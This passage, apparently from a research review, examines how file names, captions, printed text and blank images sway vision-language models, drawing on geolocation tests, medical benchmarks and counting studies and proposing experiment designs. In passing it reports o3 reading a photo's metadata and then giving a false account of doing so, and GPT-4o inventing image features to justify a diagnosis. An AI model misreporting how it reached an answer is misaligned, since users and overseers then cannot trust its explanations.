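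The true name therefore made the answer more specific, and the model rejected the false one. But the user reported only one reply for each version, at a setting that allowed random variation, and didn't try a meaningless name. The true name may also have affected what the model mentioned more than what it could recognise. When Erik asked through the API where the photo was taken, the model identified the tower, and another user got it to guess Groningen by insisting on an answer. The general question "what is on this photo?" didn't require a place name, and a file name containing "Groningen" may have made one seem relevant.

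The true name may also have had a subtler effect. When the image had that name, the model wrote that the Martini Hotel was "directly labeled in the image". The replies to the other two versions mention several signs, but no hotel. The hotel's sign may well be in the photo, and the name could have drawn the model's attention to it. Or the model may have taken the hotel from the file name and claimed to have seen it. The same user had earlier typed the file name and a one-sentence description of the scene into ChatGPT, apparently without attaching the photo. ChatGPT wrote a confident description that put the Martini Hotel in the foreground, with a facade "exuding elegance and charm".

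#### The beach in Cape Verde

TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff ran a more widely read test in 2025, when people were competing to see how well o3 could work out where a photo was taken. He downloaded a picture of Praia de Santa Monica, a beach in Cape Verde, from an article about the world's best beaches. He gave it to ChatGPT with only the word "GeoGuessr", a game in which players guess locations from street-level photos. After 24 seconds, o3 suggested the island of Boa Vista in Cape Verde, "specifically a stretch such as Praia de Santa Mónica".

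The reply that TechRadar printed gives only visual reasons: the colour of the water, the fine golden sand, the steady waves, and a haze that could be dust from the Sahara. It states low to moderate confidence because many other Atlantic beaches could look almost identical. Ulanoff noticed afterwards that the file name contained some location information, and wrote that he had probably given away the answer.

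He didn't run the same picture again under a neutral file name, so we don't know why o3 answered correctly. He then pasted in screenshots, and o3 failed to identify a bookshop but correctly placed him outside a Manhattan restaurant whose name was visible on a sign. These were different pictures, so they can't show how much the file name contributed to the first answer. The beach photo had also appeared in a published article, so o3 might have learned it in training.

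o3 could quite believably have identified the beach from the pixels alone, even though sand, waves and haze hardly seem enough. It has found places from similarly thin clues when the original file was not available. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* used screenshots of the author's pictures, which he pasted into Microsoft Paint, flipped and saved again to remove the metadata. From a photo of rocks and a home-made flag, o3 correctly placed the scene within 8 km of Gorak Shep in Nepal. For a featureless plain on the border between Texas and New Mexico, it chose the right region and a point about 110 miles away. It failed on a dorm room, a patch of lawn and a close-up of a brown river. The post doesn't give the names of the new files, so we can't rule out that those names helped.

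A few extra chats with different file names could have made the beach test much more informative. If o3 had identified Praia de Santa Monica under "x7f3q.jpg" in five fresh sessions, it would not have needed the original name, but if it had succeeded only under that name, the name would be the likely cause. A false name from a similar coast, such as "fuerteventura.jpg", would have tested whether o3 relied on the file name over the image.

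#### False GPS coordinates

In 2025 Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, tested o3 with a false cue, although the cue was in the images' metadata, not the file name. He first played o3 over five rounds and narrowly lost. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 got all five countries right and twice came within a few hundred metres of the correct location. To find out whether o3 was relying on hidden data, Patterson put false GPS coordinates into the images' EXIF fields.

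The coordinates pointed to the suburbs of Bangkok. o3's reply, which Willison quotes in part, called this "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo" and concluded that someone had faked the data or the camera had stored an old position. Patterson wrote that o3 ignored the false coordinates and still found the real locations, which he took as evidence that its skill came from visual reasoning and web searches. For the Bangkok case, "rejected" is more accurate than "ignored", since o3 had read the coordinates and compared them with the scene.

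This is better evidence than the beach example, because the false cue conflicted with the image and o3 followed the image. But Patterson had reminded o3 to read the tags with Python, which may have led it to treat them as something to check. Bangkok was also easy to reject. Coordinates from another coffee-growing valley a few hundred kilometres away would have fitted the scene, and the test doesn't show what o3 would have done with those. It also doesn't rule out that o3 uses metadata when it is correct, and Willison's second-hand report of o3 reading a photo's EXIF fields and giving a false account of doing so suggests that it sometimes does.

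#### Benchmarks that hide the names

*VendorBench-100* (2026), which tested 36 systems on 100 real and fake images, renamed its files "001.jpg", "002.jpg" and so on because vision-language models can read file names. The fast radio burst benchmark also removed informative names, so neither test measured how such names affect answers.

Either group could add that measurement with little extra work by running the same images again under true and false names, as long as the software passed the names to the models. *VendorBench-100* has a registry of descriptive names that contain the labels, and the fast radio burst benchmark has a list of true labels that lets researchers match the answers image by image.

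### What should make the effect larger or smaller

No one has measured how the effect of a file name varies with the image, the name or the question. Related experiments suggest some patterns, but applying them to file names is conjecture.

#### Clear and ambiguous images

A false name should have more influence when the picture is hard to recognise, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports for other cues. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* suggests a possible reason but does not measure it. The model may rely on the text instead when an unusual image is difficult to label and it has not yet settled on an interpretation.

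The switch rate may therefore understate the influence of names on difficult images, because it leaves out every image that the model failed to recognise under a random name. A tester could blur the same photos in several steps and measure the follow rate at each step. Each level of blur would need its own random-name baseline, because models make more mistakes on blurrier pictures and so match the false name by accident more often. If the corrected follow rate stayed flat as the blur increased, the conjecture that names have more influence on difficult images would be wrong.

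#### Plausible and absurd names

The two informal tests with false cues both used absurd ones. Big Ben looks nothing like the Martinitoren, and Bangkok is on the wrong continent for an Andean farm. The models rejected both cues. A plausible false cue would probably mislead them more often, but neither test included one.

To measure the difference, a tester could run each image with two false names, one close and one distant, such as "husky.jpg" and "teapot.jpg" for a photo of a wolf. If the switch rate were higher for "husky", plausibility would matter. But a model is more likely to confuse a wolf with a husky than with a teapot whatever the file is called, so each type of false name needs its own correction for answers that already matched it under random names.

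An absurd name can also lower accuracy without the model adopting it as the answer. The model might refuse to answer, spend its reply disputing the name, or become less certain and choose a label that matches neither the image nor the name. The formulas count these answers as accuracy losses but not as cases of following the name. If accuracy losses were much larger than the number of followed names, that would suggest that names disrupted answers more often than they changed them to match the name.

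#### Open and multiple-choice questions

The question format changes what the follow rate means. If a question has two options and the false name contains the wrong one, every wrong choice matches the name. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note the same limitation for their two-option questions. With four options, a model that spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong ones would match the false name in a third of them. In the invented example, that would be about 13 of the 40 mistakes under random names, but very few would match if the model could answer with any word. This arithmetic applies to file names as much as to any other cue.

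Asking a multiple-choice question instead of an open one may change how strongly a file name influences the model, but this is conjecture. Kisel cites other researchers' argument that choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer unaided. A list that includes "cat" might help a model recognise the animal despite the name "dog.jpg", but including "dog" would repeat the word in the false name and could strengthen its influence. An open question avoids both effects but allows a vague answer, as happened with the tower in Groningen. The question should ask for exactly the information that the name contains, so that a more specific answer isn't mistaken for better recognition. A direct comparison would use both formats with the same images and keep the multiple-choice options in the same order under all four conditions.

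#### Telling the model to ignore the name

No one appears to have measured whether an instruction such as "Ignore the file name and answer only from the picture" reduces the influence of file names. Similar instructions have had modest effects on other sources of error. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models averaged about 17% accuracy when counting features in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas-like logo with an extra stripe. Telling them to check their results or to rely only on details in the image raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

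*CounterCount* (2026) reports a somewhat larger improvement from telling models to "Count only what you actually see" and warning them that some images had been altered. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, but only to 53.8%, while people scored about 98% with or without the instruction. These models were relying on what they had learned about ordinary animals and objects, not on a label in the prompt. A file name might be easier to ignore because it is a separate, identifiable piece of text.

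Results were less encouraging when Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a written hint. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a wrong answer, attributed it to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. The model still chose that answer in 43 of 49 scenes, the same number as without the warning. However, a warning that a cue may be wrong is weaker than an order to ignore it, and this result comes from one small model.

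In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, the models were explicitly told to ignore the pictures, but the pictures still changed about a fifth of their labels. Removing the instruction but keeping the picture changed 11.6% of the labels, so the wording of the instruction also mattered. A tester studying file names should therefore run all four conditions with and without an instruction to ignore the name. If the instruction lowers the follow rate and accuracy under random names stays the same, it is working as intended. If accuracy under random names changes too, the instruction is affecting the model's answers in general, and the tester can't attribute the whole difference to the model ignoring the name.

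## How far does other text change what a model says about an image?

Researchers know much more about the effects of other kinds of text than about the effects of file names. They have added wrong opinions to prompts, put misleading passages beside photos and printed false labels on pictures. This evidence is indirect, but it is relevant because a file name is also a short text that can label an image. Naming a photo of a wolf "husky.jpg" creates much the same conflict as captioning it "a husky", because both put the wrong word in the prompt as ordinary text.

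Other kinds of text also differ from file names. A colleague's opinion carries authority, and a patient's history contains details that don't fit in a file name. People write captions to describe pictures, whereas many file names come from a camera or only serve to tell files apart, so a model may have learned to trust captions more. Words printed on a picture enter the model through the vision encoder, as pixels rather than text. Experiments with these kinds of text can show that words sometimes override a picture, and when this is more likely, but they can't measure a follow rate or a switch rate for file names.

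### Text beside the image

Some of the largest effects come from medical tests. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, gave GPT-4V 934 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, an online quiz in which each question about a medical picture has five possible answers. The model answered 61% correctly, while people who took the quiz averaged 49%. The text that came with the pictures ranged from "What is the diagnosis?" to descriptions of the patient's history and test results. GPT-4V did worse than people on the cases with the least text and overtook them as the text grew longer, but people's accuracy did not rise with the length of the text. This suggests that the model relied more on the words than people did, though the cases with long descriptions may also have differed from the others in other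 ways.

The November 2024 version of the paper, which has a different title, tests the effect of text more directly. In that version, an imaginary colleague's wrong suggestions lowered GPT-4V's accuracy from 100% to 27%. A misleading story about the patient lowered it further, to 6.8%, or about 24 of 348 cases.

The story may have had more influence than the colleague's opinion because it presented its details as facts. A file name is similar, since "melanoma.jpg" doesn't attribute the diagnosis to anyone. But a story can also contain several clues that support the same answer, while a file name usually contains one. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters, so its results could overstate or understate the effect of a file name.

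Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto found a similar drop across ten models in 2026, according to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America). They used 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams, half of them with images, and each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones. The models answered every question in its plain form and with three kinds of misleading prompt:

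| Prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would get about 25% of these questions right. On the image questions, all three prompts pushed the average below that level, so the prompts must have drawn the models towards wrong answers rather than just making them guess. The study did not test an irrelevant sentence, but extra text alone would be unlikely to push accuracy below chance.

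The misleading fact is probably the closest of the three to a false file name, because it doesn't rely on an expert's confidence. It lowered the models' scores by about 4 points on the text questions and 40 on the image questions. RSNA takes the larger drop as a sign that misleading language may override visual information. The drop may instead be larger because the models had less confidence in their answers to the image questions, which were harder for them from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would need text and image questions of equal difficulty.

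#### Text that doesn't state an answer

A prompt can shift a model's answers without suggesting a particular one. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on the records of participants in two medical studies. In one task, the model had to decide whether a person had active major depression or belonged to the healthy comparison group. It first received only a written record, without the entries that would have made the answer obvious. The researchers then added a passage mentioning that brain scan data were available, without supplying any. In other conditions, they added measurements from the scan, a picture of it, or an unrelated picture such as a photo of a dog.

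The smallest models changed the most, while larger models changed little. The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. With the written record alone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.153 and Ministral-3-3B scored 0.064. Adding scan-related material raised their scores by up to 0.58 and 0.66, respectively. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the gain appeared when the prompt mentioned the scans but included no image. Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture did not consistently lower the scores.

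The higher scores did not necessarily mean better diagnoses. The group contained 701 people with depression and 1,071 without it, so a model that answered "depression" for everyone would have an F1 score of about 0.57:

F1 = 2 × 701 / (2 × 701 + 1,071) ≈ 0.57

A model that almost never gave this answer could therefore improve its score a lot just by giving it more often. The probabilities support this explanation for at least part of the gain. After the mention of scans, both small models assigned a higher probability to depression for people who had it and for people who didn't.

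A file name such as "brain_mri_0043.png" might have a similar effect, although no one has tested this. The name contains no diagnosis for the model to follow, so a follow rate would not measure any change in its answers. A tester would need to compare how often the model gives each answer with this kind of name and with a random one.

### Text inside the image

In an early example, Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images*, showed GPT-4V a figure with photos of twelve dishes, each with its name printed underneath. The model correctly described the first dish as a steak with blue cheese butter, and without any labels it still recognised a seared steak with butter. When the researchers changed the steak's label to "Chicken Noodle Soup", the model described a bowl of dark broth with a dollop of cream. The other eleven descriptions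 changed in a similar way.

The model did more than copy the false label. The cream in its description probably corresponds to the butter in the photo, so the model seems to have reinterpreted what it saw to fit the word "soup". A test that only checked whether the answer contained "Chicken Noodle Soup" would miss this. But the example comes from a small qualitative study of an old model, and it doesn't show how often such errors happened even then.

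*Vision Language Models are Biased* also tested the effect of printed names on its counting task, where models often gave the usual number of stripes or legs for an altered picture. The researchers printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. All five models did worse, from a drop of 2.7 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.6 points for o4-mini.

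The loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the models' original accuracy. The printed name identified a brand whose logo normally has three stripes, but it didn't state a wrong number, and the models already recognised the brand from the picture. A file name such as "adidas_logo.png" could likewise strengthen an expectation without stating the answer.

Other parts of the picture mattered much more than the name. When the researchers removed the background or made it very different, average accuracy on the original task rose by 21 points, to 38%. They didn't test an unrelated word above the picture, so some of the loss in accuracy seen with the name could come from adding any text or from changing the picture's shape.

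The models that reason before answering lost more accuracy from the printed names than the others did. On the radiology study's image questions, however, misleading prompts did the most damage to models without extended reasoning. So reasoning does not reliably protect a model from misleading text, but it does not always make the problem worse either.

#### False signs and captions

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added false text to scenes in photos and mainly asked models to estimate the coordinates where the photos were taken. For a subset of the photos, the researchers also asked two models to name the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 24.3% on one collection of photos to 62.5% on another, so a single average can be misleading even for the same model and question.

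The models were also poor at noticing the conflict. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini only 13.9%. Signs are often good evidence of where someone took a photo, so a model has some reason to use them. The results are therefore more relevant to a place name in a file name than to a name such as "dog.jpg" on a clear photo of a cat.

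More recent models differ widely in how well they resist printed text. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,057 samples from videos, with four-option questions. The videos had either no added text, text that agreed with the picture, or text that contradicted it. These conditions correspond to no file name, a true name and a false name, but the benchmark has no equivalent of a random name. The added text appeared on every frame, so it was much more prominent than a file name normally is.

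On the part of the benchmark drawn from the LLaVA-Video dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.8% of questions correctly when the text was false. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 27.6% correctly, close to random guessing, and Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, answered 50.2% correctly. Gemini's lead over both Qwen models was wider on TemporalBench, a set of videos that tests detailed understanding of events over time. With false text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.9% on it, Qwen3-VL-235B 26.7% and Qwen3-VL-30B 15.7%.

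The table brings together the accuracy figures from these studies:

| Study | Misleading text | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | Colleague's wrong diagnosis, beside the image | GPT-4V | 100% | 27% |
| Buckley and colleagues | Patient story, beside the image | GPT-4V | 100% | 6.8% |
| RSNA | Expert-like statement, beside the image | Average of ten models | 59.5% | 14.6% |
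| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Name of the subject, inside the image | Average of five models | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | False text, inside the video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% overall | 72.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | False text, inside the video | Qwen3-VL-30B | 50.4% overall | 27.6% |

The size of the drop does not show which kind of text affects models most. GPT-4V started at 100% because the researchers had chosen only cases that it got right, while the counting models couldn't lose more than 17 points. In the video study, the "before" figures are overall scores on the LLaVA-Video part, not scores on videos without text. The two video results can still be compared with each other because both models were given the same false text, and they show that text that strongly affects one model may not strongly affect another.

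### When models keep to the image

Several benchmarks test how models answer when an image and a text support different answers. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes three of them. MMCD pairs pictures of coloured shapes with conflicting captions, MC² uses 2,000 samples to measure whether a model's answers follow the image or the text, and CLASH tests how models behave when the two contradict each other. In one example of such a conflict, the image supports "zebra" and the text supports "giraffe". This is similar to naming a photo of a zebra "giraffe.jpg", but the text in these benchmarks is a caption or other context, not a file name.

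These benchmarks usually keep the image and the text clear, so they show how often a model follows each but not how its choice depends on their quality. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, varied the quality of both. They used 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers; an image might show a clear blue sky, for example, while the passage described it as grey. They blurred the images in steps and replaced a growing share of the passages' words with random ones.

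All four small open models tested relied more on the text as the image became blurrier, and more on the image as the text became more garbled. The type of question also mattered. With clear images and text, Qwen3.5-4B tended to follow the image for scanned documents but the text for real-world scenes. Even a slight blur made it switch to the text for documents, probably because the blur hid the small print it needed to read.

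#### How a model can favour the image but follow the text

Barua and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted these choices well:

s = βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ + π₀

Here s is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the text's answer over the image's. It is positive when the model prefers the text's answer and negative when it prefers the image's. π₀ is the model's preference when it has only the question. The researchers measured how far the passage alone (eₜ) and the image alone (eᵥ) moved that preference. The weights βₜ and βᵥ describe how strongly the model uses each kind of evidence when it has both.

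An invented example shows how this could apply to a file name. Suppose a model has to choose between "husky" and "wolf", and the question alone favors neither. The name "husky.jpg" contributes evidence of 2 with a weight of 0.6, and a clear photo of a wolf contributes evidence of −1.5 with a weight of 1. The total is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which gives "husky" a probability of about 43%. If blur weakens the photo's evidence to −0.5, the total becomes 0.7 and the probability of "husky" rises to about 67%, even though the weight on the name has not changed.

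The researchers fitted the weights on cases where they had degraded the image, the text or neither. They then used these weights to predict each model's preferences on new questions where both were degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that always followed the more confident source did clearly worse, which suggests that the models combine the two sources rather than choose one.

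On clear inputs, the text gave every model stronger evidence than the image did, on average. The researchers expected this, because a passage states its answer while a model has to interpret a picture. But Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about 56–68% as much weight as images. Multiplying the strength of the evidence by its weight shows why this model could still end up following the text:

| Questions about | Text evidence relative to image evidence | Weight on text relative to image | Combined effect |
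|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photos | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

A combined effect above 1 means that the text contributed more than the image. For documents, the two contributed almost equally, while for real-world scenes the text contributed almost twice as much as the image. Barua and colleagues therefore argue that the "blind faith in text" reported in earlier work results largely from stronger evidence in the text, which a model can follow even when it gives more weight to images.

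File names also state their labels directly, so the same could happen with them. A tester could measure the evidence from a name by asking the question with the name but no picture, then check whether the formula predicts the answers when the model receives both. This would be a new experiment, since the existing study used whole passages and compared the probabilities of two given answers. Its formula may not work as well for short names or free replies.

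#### Easy text and difficult pictures

In 2025, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka tested six models on mathematics, science and descriptions of pictures, giving them text that contradicted the image. The models mostly followed the text on easy problems and relied more on the image on harder ones, according to *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, a summary from Megagon Labs, the research group behind the study.

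In one task, the models had to find where a curve crosses the horizontal axis, given an equation and a graph that differed on one of the crossing points. For a straight line, they relied almost entirely on the equation. For more complicated curves, they tended to use the graph, perhaps because solving the equation was harder than reading the graph. In another task, the models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, given a written description and an image. They relied on the description when there were fewer than 10 links, but with 32 or more, all six models relied almost entirely on the image.

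This result and the finding that blurred images push models towards text both fit the idea that models tend to use whichever source is easier to interpret, though the two may seem to contradict each other. When Megagon Labs asked the models which source would be easier, the stronger models' answers generally matched the source they went on to use.

A file name such as "husky.jpg" is just as easy to read when the animal is far away or half hidden. The shift towards images on hard problems is therefore little reason to expect models to ignore file names when a picture is hard to make out. The blur experiment is a better guide, and it suggests that they will rely on the file name.

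Models don't always use text that would help them either. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-4V a photo of a kitchen in which someone had circled an Amazon Echo Dot, a small voice-controlled speaker, along with a caption that identified the device. When they asked for a description for someone who couldn't see the image, the model correctly named the Echo Dot. But when they gave it the same caption and asked for alt text, a short written substitute for an image, it described a circular clock on the wall.

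### Do instructions and warnings help?

Telling a model what to look at has a limited effect. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed models pictures of objects with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. They asked the models to identify each object, using neutral prompts and prompts that directed attention to shape or texture. They also had a language model search for prompts that would push the answers further toward shape or texture.

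The researchers calculated the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. Different prompts moved this share as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the model's answers matched one or the other. People don't follow such instructions perfectly either. In an earlier experiment, they chose the shape 96% of the time under neutral instructions and still about 70% of the time when told to ignore it.

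These prompts specified which visual feature to use but didn't suggest an answer, so we can learn little from them about how strongly a false label could influence a model. The results do suggest that an instruction such as "use only the picture" may change how much a model relies on each of two cues without making it ignore either one.

Warnings about misleading text can recover some of the lost accuracy. In Dietrich and colleagues' radiology study, asking the models to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy on image questions by 15.8 points. Showing the models one example of a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer raised it by 24.9 points. Neither method restored accuracy to its original 59.5%.

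Prompts for step-by-step reasoning helped much less in the video study. On the LLaVA-Video questions with false text, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B only from 27.8% to 29.5%. Qi and colleagues then built a system that processes the printed text and the rest of the scene separately, and trained it on examples of conflict. It scored 77.1% on the same questions. This suggests that the videos contained much of the information needed for the right answer, but the original model failed to use it. However, the training examples came from the same dataset as these questions. On questions from VideoMME, another video dataset, accuracy rose only from 28.4% to 42.6%.

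A warning can also change an answer without making it correct. The researchers behind *Vision Language Models are Biased* showed two models examples of animals with four and five legs, labelled with the correct numbers. They then asked the models to count the legs in altered pictures, and in one version added the hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs:

| Model | Correct without the hint | Correct with the hint | Usual number without the hint | Usual number with the hint |
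|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 60.8% | 72.5% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 8.3% | 77.9% | 13.0% |

The hint made o4-mini much less likely to give the usual number, but most of its new answers were wrong too. Counting only the usual answers would have made the hint seem very successful. GPT-4.1 improved much more, but it may not have counted better. About three quarters of the animals had five legs, as did one of the examples, so "five" was a good guess once the usual number was ruled out.

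The same problem could arise in a test of file names. A warning that the name may be wrong could make a model avoid the label in the name without helping it recognise the picture. The follow rate would fall, but accuracy might not improve. If the name is correct, the warning could make the model reject the right answer.

Asking the model directly whether the image and text conflict seems more promising, at least for stronger models. Megagon Labs reports that GPT-4o detected 87.3% of conflicts between equations and graphs in one task when asked whether the image and text matched. Smaller models benefited less. Detection rates in *SIGNPOST-Bench* were also low, so this approach doesn't work for every model or kind of image.

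A good check has to accept correct labels as well as reject false ones, because a model could catch every false label by always reporting a mismatch. Hwang and colleagues tried both kinds of label with their photos of food, asking GPT-4V to verify them. It accepted the true label for the steak and rejected "Chicken Noodle Soup", suggesting "Steak with Butter" instead. GPT-4V had described the steak as soup, but it could recognise the error when the question directed it to check the label.

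## How much can a model answer with no image, and do its explanations show it?

A random file name removes only one way for a model to answer without using the picture. The wording of a question may suggest the answer, as "grey" is the obvious guess for the colour of a pavement. The answer options may also give it away, or the model may have memorised the question from its training data. A model that does as well under "x7f3q.jpg" as under "cat.jpg" didn't need the name, but it may still have answered without using the picture.

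Testers measure how much a model can answer without an image by removing the picture or replacing it with a blank one. The model's score is then called the no-image baseline. None of the experiments in this section varied a file name, so their evidence is indirect, but they show what a test of file names could miss without this baseline.

### What the baseline measures

In the invented test of 200 images, the model got 160 right under random names. Suppose it gets 70 right when a blank square replaces every picture. Luck aside, at least 90 of the 160 correct answers then depended on the picture. For the rest, the model may have used the picture even though it could have guessed the answer without it. The baseline therefore counts the questions the model could get right without the picture, whether or not it ignored the picture when it had one.

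Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort test questions by comparing models' answers with the picture, the text, both or neither. A question may be answerable from either source, from only one of them, or only from the two together. The researchers warn that models' answers alone can mislead. A model that reads charts badly will fail a chart question with or without the chart, which makes the chart look irrelevant. A test of file names needs a few more comparisons:

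| What the model receives | Compare with | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | Chance | The options give away the answer |
| Question and options | Options only | The wording helps, or the model remembers the question |
| Question, options and a true name | The same with a random name | The name alone can supply the answer |
| Question, options, a random name and the picture | The same without the picture | The picture helps |

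### Medical questions with blank images

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, took 60 questions from an Italian state exam for doctors. They chose questions that explicitly called for reading an image, such as an X-ray, a heart trace or a photo of a skin lesion. Each came with a description of the patient and five possible answers. Four models answered the questions with the real images and again with the same blank placeholder in place of every image, ten times each. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

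| Model | Fall in points | Real images | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 83.2% (74.6–91.7) | 55.3% (44.1–66.6) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.5 | 88.0% (81.3–94.7) | 79.5% (69.7–89.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6 | 82.8% (73.7–91.9) | 77.2% (66.6–87.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.4 | 83.7% (74.3–93.0) | 81.3% (71.7–91.0) |

With blank images, three of the four models scored above the 74.8% average of people who took the 2024 exam. But 60 questions is a small sample. Gemini's score dropped by one or two questions and Claude's by three or four, while the intervals are 13 to 23 points wide. Because each model answered the same questions both times, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. An interval for the drop would be more informative, but the researchers give intervals only for the separate scores.

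The researchers describe GPT-4o's large drop in score with blank images as the strongest sign that a model used the images. They also note that it scored so low largely because it refused to answer. Refusing is a sensible response to a blank image, but it counts as a wrong answer, so the drop reflects both lost information and refusals. It doesn't show that GPT-4o relied more on the real images than the other models did. The high scores with blank images are also ambiguous, because the researchers didn't test whether the models had memorised the questions.

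All four models confidently described findings in images they were not shown. GPT-5-mini, given a blank in place of a chest X-ray, described regularly spaced objects on the skin, not in the lungs, and correctly concluded that they were electrodes. When a heart trace was missing, it described an upper chamber beating faster than the lower one and again chose the right diagnosis. Gemini made up the brightness of the fluid in two missing brain scans and answered incorrectly, although it had answered correctly with the real scans.

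GPT-4o declined to answer a question about an endoscopy. On a question about a skin lesion, it identified the lesion correctly and cited "comedo-like openings" and "pseudo-horn cysts", features that doctors look for under magnification. GPT-4o seems to have invented these features, since neither is among the case details listed by Felizzi and colleagues, who treat its explanation as sound reasoning from the text.

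### What the answer options give away

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of tests at Microsoft Research. They removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from NEJM, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA. GPT-4o lost about 30 points on the NEJM questions and one point on the JAMA questions. The no-image baseline therefore depends on both the model and the test, so a tester can't use a baseline from one test for another.

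The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would get 20% right. Without the images, GPT-5 got 37.7% right (66.3% with them), and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. GPT-4o got 3.4%, again because it often refused to answer.

Changes to the options suggest where the extra correct answers came from. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-5's score without images fell to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions, and o4-mini's stayed the same. The effect was larger when they replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions:

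| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Irrelevant options made the questions easier when the images were included. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance, even though the correct diagnosis was still on the list. Many of these questions were little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the original set of options was almost the only text that could identify the case. GPT-5 had probably relied on how those options related to each other, or had memorized them as a set.

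In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, and nearly all of those would now be wrong. GPT-5 gave the new correct answer about half the time, so the images did influence it. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

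### From older benchmarks to current models

According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), early datasets of questions about pictures contained many that a model could answer from language alone. In 2017 and 2018, researchers built balanced versions of these datasets, and test sets with different answer patterns, to detect models that answered this way. A 2024 audit by Chen and colleagues still found that models could answer a substantial fraction of the questions in popular benchmarks without the image.

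Removing questions that text-only models can answer has not stopped models from answering without the image. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, was filtered this way, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images, compared with 76% with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the score without images averaged 70–80% of the score with them.

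That ratio overstates how much models can answer without images, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of about 71%. The researchers also report that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, which is a gain of 37 points.

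Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, on which GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter removed questions the models had guessed correctly by luck as well as those that can be answered without the image, and the text of many remaining questions probably suggests a wrong answer. The score on the filtered set is therefore not a pure measure of vision either.

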